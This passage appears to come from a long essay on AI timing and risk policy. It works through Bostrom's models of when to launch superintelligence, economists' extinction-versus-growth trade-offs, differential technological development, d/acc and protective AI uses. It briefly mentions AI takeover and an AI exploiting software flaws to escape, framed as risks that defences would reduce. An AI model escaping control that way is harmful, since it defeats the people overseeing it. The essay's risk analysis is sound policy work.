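In his paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later work. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes people today have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at about 0.07% a year, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average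 (1/0.0007).

If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If launching carried a 97% risk of extinction, the average person could expect 42 more years of life (0.03 × 1,400), slightly more than the 40 they have now. But humanity would almost certainly be extinct by the next day, so the figure gives no reason to think that launching lowers catastrophic risk. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

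The result also depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result also assumes that everyone would have access to the 1,400 years. If only a tenth of people received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%, but the other nine-tenths would bear the risk and gain no extra years.

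The model also leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

### How long the living should wait

Bostrom's next model lets the risk from AI fall while people wait. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and let m₁ be the chance after a successful one, 1/1,400. As before, r is the risk from AI and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to launch is when:

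s × r + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − r), which gives r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

The left side is the benefit of waiting, which is the fall in AI risk plus a small term for the time people live before the launch. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have succeeded. This is almost the earlier threshold rule, r = d/(s + d), with one person's chance of dying in place of humanity's.

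That substitution greatly changes the answer, because a person's yearly risk of 2.5% is 25 times a background hazard of 0.1%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk falls to about 19% for the living, compared with 1% for humanity. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone should therefore launch at once if the standard is the interests of the living, but only after more than 20 years if it is the interests of humanity.

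Bostrom then adds three refinements. He discounts future years of life, so each counts 3% less than the year before. He assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. He also accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, so he makes each additional year worth somewhat less than the last.

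The table gives his best delays when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk a year. Each refinement is added to those above it. The last row applies the earlier threshold rule for humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| What counts | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of the living | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
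| With a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good afterwards | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With risk aversion | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Humanity's survival only | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 42 years |

Even the longer waits in Bostrom's models end in a dangerous launch. With all three refinements, people alive today would accept the launch of a system that starts with a 50% risk of extinction once that risk had fallen to about 21%.

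The best time to launch depends on how fast safety improves. In the basic model, developers of a system that starts with a 50% risk should wait 3.9 years if safety work halves the remaining risk every year. If safety work removes only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because too many people would die before the system became much safer. But with the 3% discount rate, the same slow progress justifies waiting 29 years.

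Discounting matters so much because most of the promised benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 years of present life, and the 40-year life about 18. The cutoff for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life after launch raises it to 72%, and adding Bostrom's level of risk aversion then lowers it to 61%. He takes that level from health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives, but nobody can test it on lives of 1,400 years.

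A better life after the launch strengthens the case for launching early only up to a point. With the 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify immediately launching a system with a risk above 34%, because waiting would make people more likely to reach that future.

The constant death rate in these models also exaggerates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to only about 0.8% of the population a year. The rate among today's people will rise as they age, but for now a delay means about a third as many deaths as the basic model implies. With a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold at 10% safety progress falls from 19% to about 7%. The best delay for a system that starts at 20% is then years instead of eight months.

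### Capability first, then a pause

Bostrom's phased model, in which safety work goes fastest just after the decisive system exists, favors a short pause at that point. In a typical version, safety work removes the remaining risk at a rate of 5% a year until the system exists. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, before falling to 25% for the next year, 5% for another five years and 2% after that. Work in the first 16 months with the system therefore removes almost half the remaining risk, while five years of earlier work removes less than a quarter.

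If that system is five years away, the best pause before deployment is about four months for a starting risk of 5%, nine months for 20%, 16 months for 50% and just over two years for 80%. Several of these pauses end exactly when a fast phase ends, because waiting then suddenly becomes less useful. The lengths therefore depend closely on the phases, which Bostrom chose for illustration.

He also lets the planner speed up the early stage. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan for people alive today is to skip all five years of preparation, build the system immediately and pause for 16 months before deploying it. Deployment then comes about four and a half years sooner than if the planner had waited five years and paused for nine months.

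Hurrying in this way increases existential risk. On the model's assumptions, the AI risk at deployment is about 10.5% on the hurried plan and 9.4% on the slower one. The hurried plan avoids only about 0.3 percentage points of background risk, if Ord's figures are right. The hurried plan is better for people alive now because, at the model's death rate, about 11% of them would die during the slower plan's extra four and a half years.

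A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would use the five years of preparation and then pause for about 37 years, again assuming Ord's background risk. Measured from the start of the pause, humanity's chance of survival would be about 94%, compared with 91% for a nine-month pause. But about 60% of the people alive at the start would die during the pause. The best length of pause can therefore differ by decades between the two perspectives, even with the same estimate of AI risk.

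Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to jump than to fall around this time, which is another reason to keep the pause short. Most people die of ageing and other medical problems, so only medicine could quickly reduce the average death rate, and new treatments would take time to reach billions of people.

If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the best pause for a 20% starting risk would shrink from nine months to about four. If the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would grow to 16 months, and for an 80% risk it would grow from about two years to more than seven. Progress against ageing could therefore make people more willing to wait for safer AI. Treatments would not have to arrive first, because people who knew one was coming could already expect to live longer.

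Safety tests can also benefit people alive today on average while increasing the risk of extinction. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, adding tests shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People alive today still gain on average because the tests allow an earlier launch when the system looks safe. In another scenario, tests lengthen the wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%.

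### Old and young

People alive today do not all have the same interest in faster AI development. Suppose a system starts with a 50% risk of catastrophe and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. In the basic model, someone with 10 years left to live should want it launched after about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want it launched after almost 13 years. People who are ill or very poor also have less to lose. Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, AI should come sooner than his averages suggest.

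Family ties might soften the conflict. A grandmother may accept a later date for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Some people believe that a life of about 70 years is complete and that more years add little. They should prefer a later launch, because with an earlier one the young could lose most of a full life and the old would gain little. Bostrom suspects that this view mostly reflects the poor health and loneliness of old age today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is evidence that old people value their lives, but it cannot show how much they would value another thousand years.

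### Extinction risk in exchange for wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more, and the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

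A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c. Another year of AI adds 0.1 × c × u′(c) to the value of each later year, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption, and it risks losing 1% of u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

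u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = 10% / 1% = 10

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and is assumed to be 6 today. It rises as people get richer, and rises faster when γ, the curvature of utility, is higher. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. The last column gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for unlimited wealth.

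| γ | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction | Largest risk for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3-fold | 7.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% | 7.7% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-third reduction in humanity's chance of survival in exchange for making people 55 times richer. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a limited risk. If γ is 1.5, the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the planner stops after about eight years.

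Longer lives weaken that limit. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, every figure in the last column would be at least 50%, because the added years would be worth as much as the years people already expected, even without extra wealth. But this applies only if the calculation is about existing people. If the world can support a fixed number of people, longer lives leave room for fewer births, so the total number of years lived stays the same. A cure for ageing is then worth much less from an impersonal perspective, though it would still spare people illness and grief.

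Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious than Bostrom. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, once AI can do all valuable work better than people. They expect such AI to take over the main decisions in the economy, partly because companies that kept slower human decision-makers would lose to companies that replaced them. The outcome then depends on whether the AI is aligned.

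Growiec and Prettner find that, with realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, the planner might prefer never to develop such AI. Only utility that grows without limit, as in the first row of the table, can overturn this result, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research. They may understate the danger because they consider only the risk from an AI takeover, not accidents or deliberate misuse.

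These results differ from Bostrom's largely because the calculations assume different benefits from AI. More wealth has a limited benefit for a person who is already comfortable, while in Bostrom's model superintelligence gives them 35 times as many years to live. The more cautious calculation is therefore more relevant to someone who doubts that AI would soon cure ageing.

### Objections to counting only the living

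Haggstrom is alarmed that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found the movement for protecting future generations, now analyses the date without counting their interests. Bostrom says that he has set the impersonal perspective aside. Haggstrom calls this a deniability clause, because readers may take the paper as a recommendation to hurry while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one perspective implies.

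Haggstrom also objects that the models measure well-being rather than what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question as absurd. Many people care about what happens after they die, and may want humanity to continue even if they would not benefit.

A reader commenting on the online version of Bostrom's paper makes the related criticism that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another reader replies that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cites falling birth rates as evidence. Low birth rates are weak evidence of how people feel about extinction, though, since a couple can choose to have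 no children and still want other people's children to have a future.

Bostrom answers that he would not argue the person-affecting perspective is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, perhaps as one voting bloc in a "moral parliament" where each ethical theory has delegates, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it also means that nobody should use his launch dates to guide policy without first accounting for the other parts of that view.

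Even a little concern for future generations makes the best launch date considerably later. In the basic model with a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly safety progress, people alive today do best by waiting 9.4 years and launching at a risk of 19%, which gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

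Haggstrom's last objection is that Bostrom leaves out consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for building superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, since patients normally decide whether to have an operation. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom says that one can analyse a patient's options without deciding for the patient. But unlike a patient who accepts a dangerous operation, a company or government that launches superintelligence would also be risking the lives of people who had refused.

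## Speeding up some uses of AI and slowing others

Most of the calculations so far assume that all uses of AI arrive on the same date. But software that detects outbreaks doesn't have to arrive at the same time as an agent that can take over computer networks. If people could get the protective uses soon and the dangerous ones late, there would be less of a trade-off between the risks of hurrying and the risks of waiting.

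### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a technology that is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories. A few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do little damage, but a single violation of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps which come first. Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

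He also wanted superintelligence early, partly because it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous nanobots and the arrival of adequate defences. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether that label depends on what people are worried about at the time; in 2002 they worried more about nanotechnology. Even so, he is coming to think that using superintelligence for protection may be essential.

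*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea to advise funders and regulators to consider a whole portfolio of technologies, because the best protection against one may come from a different field. A separate chapter by Sandberg, one of the co-authors, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, explains the main options. A *safety technology* changes the dangerous technology itself, as code locks on nuclear weapons do. A *defensive technology* reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology, and a *substitute* provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels. For AI, alignment research would produce safety technologies, better-secured computers would be a defensive technology, and a narrow tool could substitute for a general agent.

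The approach works only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps both conditions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought a related idea to the technology industry in late 2023. Fortune (2023) describes his essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin calls his philosophy "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) applies it to physical security, biology, computers and information.

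His main addition is a condition on who controls the protection. A government that watched everyone might stop most attackers, but he warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk". One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He therefore prefers protections that people can use and check for themselves, such as air filters and open-source vaccines. That preference largely excludes the surveillance that Bostrom listed in 2002 as a way to reduce risk. A protection that millions of people have to adopt separately may also take longer to roll out than one a government can install.

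### Bringing protective uses of AI forward

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the same reasoning to different uses of AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Some of the applications they want sooner, such as forecasting and fact-checking, would help people understand their situation. Others would help rivals cooperate. An AI could search for agreements that human negotiators miss, or inspect a weapons site and report only whether the owner was keeping to a treaty. The rest would address particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research, securing computers or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

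They think people could realistically bring such a tool forward by months, or by years in some neglected cases, but not by decades, because companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become possible. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can change which capability comes first.

Suppose a model able to recognise disguised pathogen genes appears in January, and one able to disguise them appears in July. If developers take nine months to turn the January model into a screening tool, the tool arrives in October, three months too late. If they have prepared everything they can and need only four months, it arrives in May, even though the models appear on the same dates.

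Much of this preparation concerns data. People working on a danger can collect examples of good work, records of past mistakes and tests that score an AI's answers automatically. As soon as a good enough model exists, developers can then train it for the task. They can also write *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks a job into steps. The bot that won the Metaculus Cup after less than 150 hours of work suggests that this can take little time.

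A tool also needs users, and some ways of attracting them don't require a larger model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest building better interfaces, earning a reputation for reliability and getting important institutions ready to adopt the tool. Some users will need privacy technology before they trust an AI with their records.

As AI does more research, a company's decision about where to use its computing power increasingly determines which research gets done. Anthropic's 14-day head start for safety work is a small example, and Forethought's proposal would extend this to other protective research. A company can move computing power from one purpose to another without buying more.

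Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and perhaps more than half later. They also admit that some of the tools could do harm. Better coordination might help a small group take power, and a tool that made promises credible could also make threats credible.

### Judging a proposal

Someone deciding whether to support a protective use of AI can ask five questions:

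1. Which danger would it reduce, and how?
2. What currently holds the protection back?
3. Would more capable AI remove that obstacle, or would something else?
4. Who else would gain the capability?
5. Would the protection be in place before the danger?

The answer to the third question determines whether a proposal is a reason to speed up AI development in general. If the obstacle is money, manufacturing or permission, a more capable model will do little to remove it but may still add to AI risk.

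Sandberg's example of encryption shows how a good proposal answers the questions. Large quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption. Mathematicians can design replacements that resist them, which addresses the problem directly and gives an attacker little help. Google and the US National Security Agency are among those trying to get the replacements into use before the computers are powerful enough. Replacements that arrive just before then will still be too late for some secrets, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them later.

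#### Early detection of pandemics

An engineered virus could infect a large part of the population before anyone notices. Laboratories can look for pathogens in sewage, and Buterin imagines pocket devices that could detect a virus in a single breath. Early detection would let people put on masks, stay at home if infected and start work on a vaccine.

This example uses invented figures to show how much each delay matters in detecting a virus and responding to it. Suppose that infections in a city of 10 million double every four days, and that the virus becomes detectable in sewage once 10,000 people have caught it. It then takes 3 days to collect the next sample, 7 to process it, 3 to analyse the data and 14 for officials to act.

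| Improvement | Delay | Infections when officials act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 days | 1.1 million |
| AI makes the analysis instant | 24 days | 640,000 |
| Laboratories take 2 days instead of 7 | 22 days | 450,000 |
| Officials plan ahead and take 4 days instead of 14 | 17 days | 190,000 |
| All three | 9 days | 48,000 |

In this example, instant analysis with AI prevents more than 400,000 infections. Planning the response prevents about twice as many and requires no AI. Money for more sampling sites could help as much as any of these changes. Detecting the virus at 1,000 infections instead of 10,000 would reduce every figure in the last column by nine-tenths.

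More capable AI would help most with recognising a pathogen unlike any in the records. Existing software can compare a sample with known viruses, but someone designing a pathogen could avoid close matches. A better model might work out which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous. It would also be the part of the project most useful to an attacker, who could use it to choose a design. Developers could share the alarm system widely and keep that model in a few secure laboratories.

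The other parts give attackers little help, although they could threaten privacy if officials used health data to track people. Buterin proposes cryptography that lets people contribute readings without revealing who they are.

Detection will probably be ready in time if somebody pays for it, because sewage monitoring already exists and is useful against natural outbreaks too. But it reduces risk only if people can act on the alarm. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, air filters have already reduced the spread before 60% of people follow the advice on masks and isolation. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filtering halves this to 1.5, and the advice prevents 60% of the infections that those who follow it would have caused. Each infected person then infects an average of 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.96, others, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters,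 the average would be 1.92 and the outbreak would keep growing.

On these answers, early detection deserves support now, including its AI component. It is a weak argument for getting frontier models sooner.

#### Automated repair of software

Attackers, or an AI acting without permission, could exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids, laboratories or AI companies. Repairing these flaws would make it harder for attackers to steal a dangerous model and harder for the model to escape. It could therefore reduce AI risk as well as background risk.

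Until recently, finding the flaws was a large part of the problem. The hundreds that Anthropic's models found in 2026 suggest that more capable AI has removed much of that obstacle. People still have to recognise which flaws threaten security and release the fixes. The fix for the Brotli flaw went unreleased for months because nobody recognised the flaw as a security problem. A capable model could search for other harmless-looking errors, write fixes and check that these don't break anything.

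Unlike most work on pandemic detection, this proposal gives some reason to want better models, but it also helps attackers much more. Criminals can use a model that identifies dangerous software errors to choose where to attack, and even a published repair can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions.

Developers can respond by giving defenders access first. Suppose defenders get a new model 60 days before attackers have anything as good, and take 10 days to find and repair a flaw. If users install the repair within another 20 days, they are safe a month before the attackers catch up. If the flaw is in factory equipment that takes 200 days to update, its owners are exposed for 150 days.

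A model twice as fast would reduce those 150 days only to 145. Disconnecting the equipment from the internet during the head start might remove most of the danger. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to disconnect it.

*Formal verification*, in which a programmer proves mathematically that software has certain properties, also favors defenders. An attacker gains much less from a proof that a program is secure than from a list of its flaws. Proofs have been too expensive for most software, and AI might make them cheaper. Some flaws would remain, because proofs cover only the properties somebody thought to specify.

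The best version of the proposal would therefore give defenders early access to the model, pay for installing fixes as well as finding vulnerabilities, and start with the systems whose failure would be most serious. Releasing the same model without restrictions could increase risk, even if its developers advertised it as a security tool.

### Who pays for protection

Some investors think protective technologies can become ordinary businesses. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, advertised a "defensive acceleration" programme at the company builder Entrepreneur First before 2025. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Another 12 weeks of help with raising money followed. Such companies can cover their costs if customers will pay for the protection, as they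 often do for computer security.

Pandemic protection is harder to sell, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't buy it. Buterin also wants protective tools to be open-source, which makes it harder for their inventors to charge for them. In January 2025 he reported progress on open-source vaccines and medical imaging, and said several recipients of grants from Balvi, a fund he supports, were building successful businesses. But the leading vaccines and most of the other leading projects he cares about were still proprietary. He gives no estimate of how much any of this work has reduced risk.

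He has also proposed using AI to distribute grants through *deep funding*. Jurors decide which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. The jurors compare projects because people are bad at judging a project's value to the whole world. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding could help fund obscure software that many other programs depend on. Like other uses of AI assessment, it would be less reliable for projects unlike any the jurors had judged.

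Early purchases can also make a protection cheaper. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, a panel costs about 11% of its original price after ten doublings. If disinfecting lamps or air testers followed a similar pattern, governments that bought them early would lower the price for later buyers. This could bring protection forward by years without changing the pace of AI.

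### Mistaking a danger for a protection

Nielsen mainly objects that people often disagree about what counts as protective. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help people keep up with AI. Others find them obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence people's minds. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who could vaccinate his own side before releasing a disease.

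Past predictions about the military effects of technology are not encouraging either. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors allowed the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used his work to build stealth aircraft.

Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes much easier. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. People can also learn from earlier versions if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. He expects prediction to work worst for general-purpose technologies, which include the most capable AI models. This is a reason to judge particular applications, as the five questions do, rather than try to decide whether a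 new model is protective.

A funder can do good on average even if some of the projects it supports turn out to be harmful. Suppose 70% are protective and the rest are harmful. The funding then does more harm than good only if a harmful project does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as a protective one does good (0.7/0.3). A mistake about a tool that attackers can copy might easily be that damaging, while a mistake about air filters probably wouldn't be.

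Nielsen recommends having independent evaluators from different backgrounds assess a technology, and repeating the assessment as the technology develops. Repeating it is particularly important for AI, since a new model can change who benefits from a tool. A system for inspecting software might favor defenders while only they can use it well, then favor attackers once AI makes it easy for anyone to use.

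### Feeding the race

Protective projects can also speed up development of the AI they depend on. They pay AI companies for access, produce training data and tests that may improve models' other skills, and give governments another reason to want the most powerful models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that improvement on one task can spread to others, and prefer tests where this happens less. Improvement on a test of whether a model can spot a misleading statistic in a public-health report would probably spread less than improvement on a test of its general ability to do research.

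The earlier estimates of how a year's delay affects risk can be used to estimate how much a protective project could speed up AI and still reduce overall risk. In one example, an early slowdown of a year removed 0.5 percentage points of AI risk, while Ord's figures implied that it added about 0.07 points of background risk. Each day that advanced AI arrived sooner would then add about 0.0012 points overall. A project that removed 0.01 points of risk would still reduce the total if it brought advanced AI forward by a week, but not by two.

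The limit is much stricter close to the decisive moment. In the example of a pause once the system exists, a year of safety work would remove 4 points. The same project would then do more harm than good if it shortened that time by even one day. The rates of safety progress behind these numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests being more careful about side effects as AI becomes more dangerous.

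A small charity that pays for access to an existing model is unlikely to bring advanced AI forward by even a day, but a national programme to build the most powerful possible model for defence might bring it forward by months. Anyone proposing such a programme should first show that existing models can't do the job.

### Doing without agreement

One funder can speed up a protection without anyone else's permission. If ten funders consider a good project and each has an independent 20% chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But a delay fails if any one developer goes ahead. Likewise, if each of ten developers has a 20% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one builds it is about 89%.

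Sandberg considers this a major advantage of speeding up protections, but it is an advantage only if the project is good. If all ten funders mistake a harmful project for a protective one, any one of them can start it. Freedom to act alone is therefore safest for projects like air filters, where a mistake would mostly waste money.

Slowing dangerous uses is harder, but not always hopeless. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having although they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has prevented or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and one authority makes the decision. Training the largest AI models requires such facilities, but many people want the technology and no single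 authority decides.

Buterin found one criticism of his original essay particularly compelling. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, people might not have time to build enough protection, so they would also have to slow the development of dangerous AI. He first proposes legal liability for those who use, provide or develop AI that causes harm. He thinks this would stay useful for longer than rules based on the cost of training. A proposed Californian law applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. However, liability would do little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster.

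If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each large AI chip would stop working unless it received three signatures a week, each from a different international body. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt one country or its army. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a 90% cut would return the world to its level of about two and a half years before, and a 99% cut to its level of five years before.

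Such a cut would stop a laboratory designing vaccines on industrial chips as well as one training a dangerous agent, unless the vaccine work could run on the consumer hardware that Buterin would exempt. It would also create an overhang, since all the chips could restart when the signatures resumed. Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap, because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. Governments would therefore need working protective tools, and the equipment to use them, before they turned the chips back on.
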